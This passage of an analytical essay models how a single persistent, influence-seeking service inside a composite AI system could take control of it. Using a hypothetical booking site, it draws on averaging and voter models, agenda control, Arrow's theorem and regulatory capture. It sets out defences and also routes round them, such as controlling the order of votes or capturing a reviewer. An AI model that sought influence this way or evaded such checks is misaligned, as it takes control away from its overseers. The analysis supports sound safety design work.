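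In Madison's account, citizens obstruct a faction because they have their own interests and can vote to defend them. The bounded services may have neither interests nor votes. The coding services lose nothing when the purchasing service gets its way, and nine indifferent services don't balance a tenth as rival factions would. A captor that needs only the reviewer's approval also doesn't need to win a majority. And the separation that makes it hard for wrongdoers to coordinate in a large system makes it equally hard to coordinate resistance to them. The same problem arises when governments divide authority among several regulators.

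### How a persistent part could appear anyway

None of these defences stops developers from producing a long-range planner. Soares thought that one of the silos would have to be capable of long-range planning. Rohin Shah, who discussed Drexler's report on LessWrong, was more sympathetic to it. He noted that the methods of the time produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and that it was unclear how anyone would get very long-term planning out of them. The only concrete route he found somewhat plausible was powerful reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in a very complex environment. If doing well there requires long-range planning, the training may produce an agent that plans that way. Shah thought that Drexler had engaged too little with this scenario.

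Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, so this route to capture looks more open than it did in 2019. However, an agent can plan without being persistent.

Shah also described two bounded services that could handle long jobs together. One thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and the other carries out the next step. Another commenter asked what would stop the planning service from returning a plan that involved deceiving people or acquiring resources, and Shah conceded that it could. Those aims would then be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it. He expected them to be easier to find and fix there, though he couldn't say exactly why. On the booking site, a written plan could make the system persistent even while every service that worked on the plan remained bounded.

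Delegation can have a similar effect without any accident in training. Peter McCluskey, an investor who has written about Drexler's ideas, imagines founding a pizza company and trying to keep it free of dangerously broad goals. At first he makes every decision and hires cooks to follow his recipe exactly. This works up to a few hundred employees, when supervision takes up most of his attention. With thousands, he has to delegate. He stops giving detailed instructions about hiring or training, and he wants the staff to balance aims such as taste and health themselves. He would still strictly limit what they spend on longer-term development, to perhaps a few percent of the company's resources.

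To build an even bigger business empire, McCluskey would stop managing and invest in many companies, rewarding them for the future profits he expects without trying very hard to predict what they spend on research. He says this clearly violates the constraints Drexler wants. He draws only a weak conclusion from the analogy, which is that the cost of human supervision will tempt people to make AI systems more agent-like, perhaps mostly after the systems surpass human ability. He still expects human-level services to arrive between a few months and a decade before broadly agent-like systems.

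The pizza company as a whole becomes more agent-like without any single employee capturing it. But each round of delegation creates jobs with open-ended instructions and some discretion over spending, and a persistent component in one of those jobs could do a great deal.

### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four points, each of which evidence could at least partly settle:

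1. **Whether persistence is enough.** Christiano expects an influence-seeking component to keep gaining ground unless something suppresses it. On Drexler's side of the argument, the same component has to get past independent checks again and again. The outcome depends on whether influence builds up faster than the risk of exposure, and on whether earlier gains survive when the company replaces a part or clears its memory.

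2. **Whether incoherence protects.** Madison's argument suggests that parts with unrelated aims will get in a captor's way. Christiano thinks a messy system gives an influence-seeker more openings. Parts that pull in different directions may block a captor, or they may simply leave it as the only one pushing steadily.

3. **Whether ordinary parts resist.** Drexler's critics work because somebody gave them the job of finding fault. Most of the services on the booking site have no such job, and it is unclear whether they would report a suspicious pattern, ignore it or help it along.

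4. **Whether position matters more than persistence.** A persistent component at the edge of a system may achieve less than a quite ordinary one that assigns the work or controls the shared memory. If so, a company would gain more by limiting what its planner can do alone than by searching ten services for the one that never stops.

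## How one stubborn member moves a group

Mathematical models of influence can show when persistence alone is enough to move a group. They represent everything a component might do as a single number, which leaves out deception and skill but isolates the effect of persistence.

### Averaging with one member that never moves

In the DeGroot model, a standard model of how groups form opinions, each member holds a position expressed as a number. In every round, each member adopts a weighted average of all the positions, including its own:

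$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that member $i$ gives to member $j$, and each member's weights add up to 1. Groups that follow this rule typically reach agreement.

A stubborn member influences others but never changes its own position, because it puts all its weight on itself. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), if stubborn members influence everyone else, the group's final positions depend only on the stubborn members' positions, not on where the others began.

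On the booking site, let 0 stand for the design the company asked for and 1 for a design that uses as much computing as possible. The purchasing service stays at 1. The other nine services start at 0, give the purchasing service a weight of 0.1 and divide the remaining 0.9 among themselves. Since they start together and follow the same rule, they move together:

$$x(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.9\,x(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x(t) = 1 - 0.9^t$$

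The nine pass 0.9 at round 22 and keep approaching 1. Giving the purchasing service less weight only delays this. With a weight of 0.01, they pass 0.9 at round 230. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work showing that one member can bring a group to any value it chooses "simply by holding its value constant".

The purchasing service can move the group even if it directly influences only one of the nine. Suppose only the planner gives it weight, again 0.1, and the nine otherwise average equally among themselves. The group's average still approaches 1, and passes 0.9 at round 207.

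In this model, one service can move the other nine through persistence alone. But the model assumes that the nine have unlimited time and that the company's request has no lasting influence on them.

### Resets, anchors and opponents

If the company returns the nine services to their original instructions after every fifth round, they never pass $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$ before dropping back to 0, however long the purchasing service keeps going. This corresponds to using bounded services that stop after a task and keep no memory. Staggered resets also protect the group. If a fifth of the services reset in each round, the average after each reset settles at about 0.29.

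The effect of a reset depends on where the service starts again. A new coder that reads the group's current position from the shared memory resumes where its predecessor stopped. If all nine do this, they pass 0.9 at round 22, just as they did without resets.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an anchor, the weight a member keeps on its original position whatever the others do. In the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), lightly adapted, the rule is

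$$x(t+1) = (I-\Theta)\,W\,x(t) + \Theta\,x(0)$$

where $W$ contains the weights between members and $\Theta$ contains each member's anchor, from 0 for none to 1 for complete stubbornness. Let each of the nine services keep 0.2 on its original assignment, give 0.1 to the purchasing service and divide the remaining 0.7 among the nine. They stop moving when

$$x = 0.1 + 0.7x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{0.1}{0.1+0.2} = \frac13$$

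On the booking site, an anchor would be a routine in which the services reread the company's request before every decision and give it a fixed weight. This limits the captor's influence without erasing what the services have learned. The services have to reread the original request, because if the purchasing service can edit the stored copy, the anchor will pull decisions toward that service's goal.

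Anchors alone must be very strong to keep the group close to zero. If each of the nine gives the purchasing service a weight of 0.1, each needs an anchor of 0.9 to stay at 0.1, which leaves no weight for its colleagues. Weaker anchors are enough when fewer members give weight to the purchasing service. If only the planner does, the same anchor of 0.2 holds the group's average at about 0.05.

The company could instead add an opponent, such as a cost controller that always stays at the original design, 0. If the nine services also give the controller a weight of 0.1, they settle where $x = 0.1 + 0.8x$, so $x = 0.5$. An opponent as stubborn and influential as the captor therefore moves the services only halfway back to the original design. The controller would also be a second component that never stops, so the company might prefer a fixed spending rule or a person in that role.

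| Round | No defence | Reset every 5 rounds | Anchor of 0.2 | Equal opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.41, just before the reset | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.41, just before the reset | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Long run | 1 | Cycles between 0 and 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

After five rounds the four groups look similar, so an operator who watched only the start could easily mistake an undefended system for a defended one.

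All these figures hold the weights fixed. Christiano's influence-seeker gains weight by being useful, which changes the result even where the defences work. If the nine anchored services raise the weight they give the purchasing service from 0.1 to 0.3, they settle at 0.6 instead of one third. The captor can move anchored members only to a limited extent by persisting, and must gain more of their trust to move them further.

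### Copying instead of averaging

The voter model covers choices that allow no compromise, such as which of two suppliers to use. Each member holds one of two opinions, and at each step a randomly chosen member copies a randomly chosen neighbour.

Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (2003) adds one biased member to an infinite group of voters. This "zealot" is slightly weaker than a stubborn member, because neighbours can convert it for a while, but it keeps reverting to its own opinion unprompted. If the voters stand in a line or on a flat grid, the zealot eventually wins over everyone. On the grid this is extremely slow, because the remaining disagreement shrinks only as $1/\ln t$.

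In a three-dimensional grid, the zealot's influence fades with distance and never reaches the whole group. Mobilia measures opinion on a scale where 0 means evenly divided and 1 means certain agreement with the zealot. In one of his examples, a voter slightly more than three steps away ends at about 0.034. The influence is weak partly because the zealot sometimes lapses, but even if the bias grows without limit, so that the zealot never lapses, Mobilia's formula gives only about 0.10.

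The difference comes from the paths along which voters copy opinions. Tracing a voter's opinion back to the neighbour it came from, then to that neighbour's source, and so on, produces a random walk. On a line or a flat grid, this walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so.

Distance does not protect ten services that share one memory, because each is a single step from the purchasing service. A finite connected group with one zealot and no opposing zealot can settle only on the zealot's opinion. Distance could matter in a composite of thousands of parts if most of them deal only with a few neighbours.

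Unlike in the averaging model, an opponent here also keeps the group from ever settling. Mobilia (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, examined groups of 1,000 in which anyone can copy anyone and several zealots never change. In the smallest case, with one zealot on each side and $N$ ordinary members, the group goes from $k$ to $k+1$ supporters of the first zealot at a rate proportional to $(N-k)(k+1)$, and goes back at the same rate. In the long run, every split from nobody to everybody is therefore equally likely, though the average is one half, as in the averaging model. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that the number of voters does not affect the spread, so a larger group would be no steadier. On the booking site, two opposed persistent components could leave the company switching between suppliers indefinitely.

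### Defences from computing

Engineers have worked for decades on systems that must keep working even when some parts are faulty or hostile. The classic treatment is *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

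Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. Adding a fourth general solves the problem, because the three lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and each follow the majority. Tolerating $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals, so ten services could tolerate three traitors.

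The guarantee covers agreement, not good judgement, so a single captor can still mislead the group while apparently staying well within that limit. A treacherous commander who sends everyone the same bad order violates neither condition. On the booking site, the procedure would stop the purchasing service from quoting different prices to the planner and the reviewer, but not from quoting both the same false price.

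To guard against bad plans, Lamport and colleagues suggest having every general report an observation and then taking a majority vote. A few traitors can then change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This works for a single battle but less well for a long series of decisions. Suppose nine services vote on each design choice. Eight vote as if by coin toss, while the purchasing service always votes for the design that uses more computing. That design then wins about 64% of the time instead of 50%, so spending on computing rises even though each decision is defensible.

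The procedure also assumes that a receiver knows who sent each message, which is not the case when the messages are unsigned notes in a shared memory. If the generals use unforgeable signatures, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors.

LeBlanc and colleagues dealt with averaging directly. In their rule, the designers choose a number $F$, the most hostile members they expect. In each round, an ordinary member does the following:

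1. It sorts the values it receives from its neighbours.
2. It discards the $F$ highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. It discards the lowest values below its own in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With $F=1$, each of the nine services at 0 discards the purchasing service's 1, and none ever moves. The paper proves more generally that ordinary members stay within the range of their own starting positions, whatever the network's structure. But if the services' honest designs start anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the purchasing service can still influence where they end up by reporting values inside that range.

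Members can stay within the range and still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe two groups of four in which every member hears its whole group and two members of the other. With $F=2$, each member discards both outsiders' values as extreme, so two groups that start apart stay apart forever, even with no hostile member present. To guarantee agreement, the network needs enough direct links between its subgroups. Under the paper's condition, ten services that all hear each other could tolerate up to four hostile members, provided each hostile member shows everyone the same value, as a shared memory would force it to. In a sparser network, a few stubborn members that connect the subgroups can disrupt the group by blocking agreement, but they cannot steer it to a value they choose.

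The rule also discards honest outliers. If only the tester discovers that a design is dangerous, the other members can't tell its warning from the purchasing service's pressure, so they ignore both.

Lamport and colleagues warn that informal reasoning is especially error-prone in this field, and later work supports this warning. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked LeBlanc's result by computer, found imprecise wording in the main theorem and several gaps in the proof, and filled the gaps.

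### Few leaders and many followers

Couzin, Krause and colleagues used a computer simulation to study how a few animals can guide a herd or a school when the rest cannot tell who knows the way (*Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, 2005). Each simulated animal avoids collisions, moves toward its near neighbours and lines up with them. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction, which they balance against staying with the group.

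Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed animals to travel accurately in the direction those animals preferred. The paper cites field evidence that about 5% of a honeybee swarm can guide it to a new nest. In simulated groups of 50, the strength of the informed animals' preference made much more difference when there were five of them than when there were one or 25. With five, a stronger preference improved accuracy but made the group more likely to break up. The averaging model has no equivalent of this breakup, because the other members never stop taking the stubborn member's position into account. If a purchasing service pushed too hard, the planner might stop consulting it.

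A later study seems to point the other way. In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (2011), Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues simulated a group in which six animals preferred one target and five preferred another. The five could decide where the whole group went if their preference was strong enough. Adding animals with no preference returned control to the six. As the group grew, this effect peaked and then weakened because random movement began to dominate.

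The researchers repeated the contest with golden shiners, a schooling fish. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one, which the species tends to favour, and then added 0, 5 or 10 untrained fish. Each condition had 18 trials. With no untrained fish, the minority swayed the group more than 80% of the time, according to Pacific Standard's *Why a Democracy Needs Uninformed People*. The majority won more often as the number of untrained fish increased ($P = 0.018$). When the researchers trained the majority to swim to yellow instead, it won 12, 16 and 11 of the 18 trials with 0, 5 and 10 untrained fish, so adding untrained fish made no measurable difference.

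The two results are compatible because the leaders faced different groups. In the simulated herds, the informed animals mostly had followers with no preference, so little opposed a steady pull. In the 2011 experiment, the leaders faced a slightly larger group that wanted to go elsewhere. Animals without a preference go along with what most of their neighbours seem to be doing, which amplifies a lone faction in the first case and the larger faction in the second. The 2005 paper had already found that when six informed animals in a simulated group of 100 wanted one direction and five wanted a very different one, the group went with the six.

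Experiments with live insects give some support to the first half of this explanation. In *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021) mixed cockroaches that preferred a scented shelter with others conditioned to have no preference. The groups reached consensus equally robustly whatever the mix, but chose the scented shelter faster and more often when more members preferred it. The 2005 simulation is weaker evidence about choices between separate options. *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* shows that models that only average directions do not reproduce how real groups choose between distinct targets.

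For the booking site, an "uninformed" service is one with no preference about computing, even if it knows a lot about everything else. If all nine bounded services are indifferent, the purchasing service is the only informed faction. If the tester and the reviewer both prefer lighter designs, the other seven may amplify that preference. Applying the fish results to the site is an extrapolation, because the minority was five of eleven informed fish, while the purchasing service is one of ten services, and the fish had to choose only once per trial.

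### Overturning a convention

It is easier to move a group that has no settled practice than to overturn a practice it already has. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the experimenters paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added people working for them, who always used a different name.

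The old name survived in the five groups where these committed members made up less than 25% (the largest share was 21%). On average, only 6% of the ordinary members in those groups were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with committed shares of 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary members switched. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra committed person changed the outcome.

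Ten groups are too few to fix a threshold precisely, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value. Their participants had a financial reason to match their partners and no reason to care which name won. When the researchers modelled members biased toward the established name, the committed minority needed to be only slightly larger to tip the group. Once a group in the naming game starts to tip, it goes most of the way, because each convert gives everyone else less reason to keep the old name. In the Friedkin-Johnsen result, by contrast, an anchor stops the group partway for good.

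Memory also has a different effect in the naming model, where shorter memories lower the threshold. Members choose the name that has worked best in the meetings they remember. Suppose one partner in ten is committed to the new name, and a member switches when more than half of the meetings it remembers used that name. A member that remembers three meetings has a 2.8% chance of having met the new name at least twice. A member that remembers twelve has about a 0.005% chance of having met it at least seven times. In the averaging model, forgetting protected the nine services because it returned them to the company's design. In the naming model, a member that forgets the old name has no such default, so its next few partners determine which name it uses.

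If the booking site's habits resemble the naming game, a single purchasing service among ten would probably fail to change them on its own, because it is well below the threshold of a quarter. But three services would exceed the threshold, and the purchasing service could reach that number by passing its goal to two others through the shared memory.

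## Whether incoherence in the whole helps or hinders a captor

In the models of influence, a captor gains power by changing what the other members think. If the group votes and its collective choices are inconsistent, a captor that controls the voting procedure may be able to steer the group without changing any member's opinion.

### Setting the order of the votes

Suppose three evaluators on the booking site choose among four plans by voting on two at a time. After each vote, they drop the loser and pit the winner against the next plan. Plan D uses the most computing.

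| Evaluator | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B | D |

The purchasing service has no vote, but it has gained agenda control, which is power over which options the group compares and in what order. It arranges three votes:

1. B meets A. Evaluators 1 and 3 prefer A, so A wins.
2. A meets C. Evaluators 2 and 3 prefer C, so C wins.
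3. C meets D. Evaluators 1 and 2 prefer D, so D wins.

The group ends at D, although all three evaluators prefer B. They voted honestly and never changed their rankings, and the log shows three ordinary two-to-one majorities. An agenda setter can produce this result without stating a position, whereas a stubborn member in an averaging model has influence only if the others give its position some weight.

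It does have to know the rankings, because only one order makes D win. Four plans can be voted on in 12 orders, because the two plans in the first vote are interchangeable. With honest voting, A wins in five of these orders, B in three, C in three and D in one. If the company drew the order at random, D would win about 8% of the time.

The setter also needs a cycle, as in this case, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A plan that beat each of the others in a direct vote (a "Condorcet winner") would win in any order, so the purchasing service would have to keep it off the list. This is harder if the evaluators write the list themselves. Dutta and colleagues prove that when members form the agenda strategically, the agendas they settle on include any Condorcet winner, provided the voting rule always selects such a plan when it is on the list.

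With few plans, cycles may be fairly rare. If three evaluators rank three plans at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%.

### McKelvey's theorem

Cycles become almost unavoidable when plans can vary by degrees in more than one respect. The political scientist Richard McKelvey established this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). Treat each option as a point in a space of two or more dimensions, and suppose each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. One possibility is that some point survives every majority vote against it, which takes an unusually balanced arrangement of ideal points. Otherwise, majority rule connects every point to every other. For any two points $x$ and $y$ there is a sequence

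$$x = z_0,\; z_1,\; \ldots,\; z_k = y$$

in which a majority prefers each point to the one before it. Whoever chooses the sequence can lead the group from any starting design to any other. The vote that ended at D is a small case of the same thing.

For example, suppose each design has two numbers, the computing it uses and the work it requires from the coders. The three evaluators' ideal designs are (1, 3), (5, 3) and (1, 7), and the group starts at (2, 4).

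| Vote | Winning design | Computing | Coders' work | Evaluators in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 4) | 2 | 4 | |
| 1 | (3.9, 5.9) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (3.9, 0.2) | 3.9 | 0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (7.7, 4) | 7.7 | 4 | 2 and 3 |

After three votes, the group has nearly quadrupled its computing, to well above the 5 units that even the second evaluator wanted. All three evaluators would now prefer (5, 3) to this design. Each new design is slightly closer to two evaluators' ideals and usually much further from the third's, so a different pair can gain a little each time while the design drifts outward. The gains are so small that this particular sequence would stop if evaluators insisted on a clear improvement before switching.

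McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that voters judge options by distance. He required only that their preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The second condition may fail in a composite built from copies of one model. If two of the three evaluators have exactly the same ideal, they always form a majority for it and no order of votes can defeat it, although a captor that deceives one of them will probably deceive the other.

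Moving a group outward is also harder than moving it back. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller describe strong forces that pull outcomes in such games toward the centre. They measure these forces with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters evenly. For three voters it is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of their ideal points, so here its radius is about 1.2. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* shows that the centre of the yolk beats any design at least two radii away. The captor's design is 5.5 units from the centre, so one more vote would undo the previous three. A captor therefore has to control when the voting stops and keep anyone else from proposing a plan afterwards.

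According to the same paper, a larger yolk makes majority rule more chaotic and easier for an agenda setter to manipulate. With three evaluators, moving their ideal points twice as far apart doubles the yolk's radius. Drexler recommends varied critics with opposed objectives because they make collusion difficult. But if the critics settle their differences by pairwise votes, the same variety may make it easier for whoever arranges the votes to manipulate the outcome.

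### Evaluators that look ahead

The route to D depends on evaluators that consider only the two plans in front of them. In the second vote, the third evaluator supports C, its first choice, against A. But D comes next, and the other two evaluators prefer D to C, so a vote for C leads to D, the third evaluator's last choice. If the third evaluator took this into account, it would support A instead, and A would win both that vote and the next. A single evaluator looking one vote ahead is therefore enough to prevent D from winning.

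No order can lead to D if every evaluator looks ahead. All the evaluators prefer B to D, so any evaluator that ranks D above another plan also ranks B above that plan. B therefore beats D and every plan that D beats, and political scientists say that B "covers" D. The options that nothing covers form the "uncovered set", which here consists of A, B and C. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) identifies exactly which options can win when voters look ahead and the winner of each vote faces the next option on the list. These options are all in the uncovered set, but sometimes other options in that set cannot win.

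The setter keeps some power even if all three evaluators look ahead. The order B, A, C, D then leads to A, the order B, D, A, C leads to B, and the order B, D, C, A leads to C. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), which also assumes fully strategic voters, concludes that how a group constructs its agenda constrains what a majority can choose. A captor that wants something at least one evaluator likes can still benefit from setting the order.

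An agenda setter can get the worst outcomes only if the components that vote are short-sighted, meaning that they judge each vote without considering later ones. A bounded component can easily be short-sighted in this way. It may be very good at comparing two plans, but if it only receives the pair and returns a verdict, it has no later votes to consider. To look ahead, the evaluators need to know the rest of the agenda and have some idea of how the others will vote. They would have neither if designers followed Drexler's advice to tell each system only what its task requires.

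The company could give the evaluators that information, but that would also make them better at strategy. A simpler repair is to keep the discarded plans and, before acting on the winner, check whether every evaluator prefers the same discarded plan to it. This would catch D immediately without requiring the evaluators to plan, but it would miss a captor that had settled for C.

### The price of consistency

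If cycles give a captor room to manoeuvre, the company might insist that the group always produce a consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1951 how restrictive that demand is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, he looked for a procedure that turns the members' rankings into a ranking for the group and meets five conditions:

1. It works for any rankings the members might have.
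2. Its result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
4. The group's comparison of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
5. No member is a dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always shares.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all five. A company that insists on the first four will therefore get a dictator.

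Arrow later defended the second condition by arguing that it makes a choice independent of the path taken to reach it. The evaluators lacked this independence. Path independence requires slightly less than a full ranking. It is enough for the group's strict preferences to be consistent, even if its ties are not. For example, the group may treat A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, while preferring A to C.

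The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every procedure that meets the weaker demand, along with Arrow's other conditions except the ban on dictators, is an oligarchy with vetoes. Some subset of members, the oligarchs (just one in a dictatorship), decides whenever they all agree, and the group never ranks one option above another if any oligarch strictly prefers the second.

If all three evaluators are oligarchs, the group reaches only one verdict on the four plans, that B is better than D, and treats every other pair as a tie. The group is now consistent and safe from D, but only because it doesn't choose among A, B and C, which leaves that choice to whoever breaks the ties.

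An oligarchy is more dangerous if the purchasing service is a member, because the service could then stop the group from ever preferring a plan that uses less computing. If ties leave the current design in place, computing can increase whenever the other members agree, but it can never decrease.

### Why a dictator may not be a captor

Arrow's dictator is someone with whom the group always agrees, which does not mean that he controls the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a character called Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is nearest. Zelig joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. He and his neighbour always vote alike, so they form a majority and the group always shares his preferences. He therefore fits Arrow's definition, even though he only follows his neighbour.

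Zelig could exist only because only some combinations of preferences can arise on his committee. If the procedure has to work for any combination of rankings, as Arrow's first condition requires, a dictator must sometimes prevail against everyone else. This gives the dictator real power over the output, but the company may have granted that power. If the company told the site to follow the planner's ranking in every case, the planner would be both a dictator in Arrow's sense and a legitimate manager.

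A captor need not be a dictator either. The purchasing service had no vote, but it led the evaluators to D using majority rule, which has no dictator when rankings can vary freely. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't imply that a coherent composite must have a captor, or that an incoherent one can't have one.

### How a group can be coherent without a dictator

Arrow's result disappears if members' preferences have a certain structure, or if they can express more than a ranking.

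The economist Duncan Black found the best-known structure in 1948. Suppose the options lie along one line, such as the amount of computing, and each member ranks an option lower the further it is from that member's ideal. If the number of members is odd, majority voting on pairs then gives a consistent ranking with the median member's ideal at the top. For example, suppose eight services have ideals of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 units of computing, and the purchasing service has an ideal of 100. The group chooses 4, whatever the order of the votes. Averaging the nine figures would give about 14.

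With an even number of members, cycles involving ties can return. One remedy is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking. On the booking site, the company could base that ranking on the original assignment, so that the phantom partly served as an anchor. Deliberation may also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes brings preferences closer to Black's pattern. The protection against cycles lasts only as long as the options differ along a single line. A captor that can propose plans could add some that also differ in how much work the coders must do, which could bring cycles back.

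Another escape is to drop the fourth condition and count positions. In the Borda count, each of the four plans gets 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, and so on. The evaluators' rankings give B 9 points, A 8, C 7 and D 6, so B wins. But if somebody removes C and D before the vote, A beats B by two votes to one. The order no longer matters, but a captor that controls the list of plans can still change the winner by deleting plans that had no chance. Evaluators can also gain by lying. If the third evaluator reports A, C, D, B instead of its true ranking, A wins with 9 points, and the evaluator gets its second choice instead of its third.

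Having members grade the plans instead of ranking them avoids some of this. Each member could call each plan good, acceptable or poor, and the group would then rank the plans by their median grade. With an odd number of members, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. One extreme grader can move a plan's median only to a grade next to it in the sorted list. But the members need a common understanding of the grades, because a similar impossibility result applies if their thresholds can differ widely. Services built on one model may well understand the grades the same way, but the varied critics that Drexler wants might not.

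Members could instead report numbers for how much each option is worth to them. The economist Amartya Sen showed that such numbers help only if one member's can be compared with another's. If the group added the numbers up, a purchasing service could win by reporting enormous values for the plans it preferred.

### Solutions looking for problems

Arrow's theorem assumes that every member ranks the options and always votes. In a scattered or unstable system, many parts have no preference about most decisions, and the parts involved change from one decision to the next.

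*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes human groups like this, which it calls "organised anarchies". Their preferences are inconsistent or vague, their members don't understand how the organisation works, and people drift in and out of decisions. Universities are the main example. The model has four fairly independent streams: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision. Each occasion for a decision is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

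Cohen and colleagues argue that a solution can exist before anyone has a problem for it, and describe a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question". The purchasing service's extra capacity is an answer of this kind. More computing would help the coders deliver faster, the tester run more tests and the researcher search more documents, so the purchasing service doesn't need them to agree on an aim. A captor with a less useful product would do worse. If its goal were slower releases, the coders would have reason to resist, though perhaps alone.

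To study how such an organisation decides, Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation with ten decisions, ten decision-makers, twenty problems and twenty time periods. In each period it works like this:

1. Each active problem attaches itself to whichever decision open to it is closest to completion.
2. Each decision-maker puts its effort into whichever decision open to it is closest to completion.
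3. The organisation makes a decision once the accumulated effort covers all the problems attached to it.

Cohen and colleagues simulated 81 kinds of organisation under four orders of arrival. A decision could solve the problems attached to it, be made "by oversight" before any problem reached it, or be made "by flight" after its problems had moved elsewhere.

On average, the organisations made all but 1.0 of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40% of the decisions solved any problems. In organisations with a hierarchy, 86% of important decisions that arrived early were made by oversight or flight, compared with 54% of unimportant early ones.

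A captor might well profit from this. If important decisions often go through while the relevant objections are attached to something else, a component that is always present with a proposal could get a good deal approved. The simulation doesn't test that, because its decision-makers all follow the same rule and none has a goal of its own. It also has no rival solutions, since it represents solutions only as a fixed rate at which effort turns into results.

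Structure made a large difference. When any problem could attach to any decision, 26% of decisions solved problems. When each problem could go to only one decision, 58% did, though decisions generally took longer. On the booking site, the equivalent would be a rule that sends every complaint about cost to the next purchasing decision. If problems can go anywhere but each decision has a single decision-maker, the organisation looks healthy because it makes almost every decision and stays stable as its workload grows, but it solves virtually no problems. A company that judged its ten services by how many decisions they completed could easily end up with this structure.

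### When persistence pays

Michael Cohen and James March later turned these ideas into advice for managers in their 1974 book *Leadership and Ambiguity*, based on research on college presidents. *Managing in an Organized Anarchy*, a summary of that advice, begins with two rules that Christiano's influence-seeker would follow without instruction: spend time and persist. Time is scarce, so whoever devotes it to decisions gains a claim on the system and becomes a major source of information. Persistence helps because an organisation that turns down a proposal today may accept it later.

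A small calculation gives an idea of how much attendance is worth. If each of the nine bounded services takes part in a given decision with probability 0.2, and the purchasing service always takes part, it decides alone with probability

$$0.8^9 \approx 0.13.$$

That is about one decision in eight, without persuading anyone.

Persistence is worth less if decisions don't last. Suppose the site adopts the purchasing service's proposal with probability $p$ in any round in which it is not in force, and reverses it with probability $r$ in any round in which it is. In the long run, the proposal is in force for a share of the time equal to

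$$\frac{p}{p+r}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.01$, the proposal is in force 91% of the time, even though the site rejects it nine times out of ten. If the site reverses decisions as readily as it adopts them ($r = 0.1$), the share falls to 50%, and with $r = 0.3$ it falls to 25%. Instability helps a captor that can lock in its gains, for example by signing a long contract for servers, but hinders one that has to win the same argument every week.

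Cohen and March's advice comes from observing people, and it depends on attention being scarce. A professor cannot go to every meeting, but a company willing to pay can start a reviewer for every decision. In a composite AI system, the designers largely determine how fluid participation is. A reviewer that always attended would remove most of the advantage the purchasing service gets from being present.

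### Dividing the overseers

The purchasing service might try to win over that reviewer. The corresponding problem in government is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modeled what happens when several regulators share the tasks and the means of monitoring. Dividing the work can protect the public even if none of them is benevolent, because each regulator has less discretion to do damage and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent.

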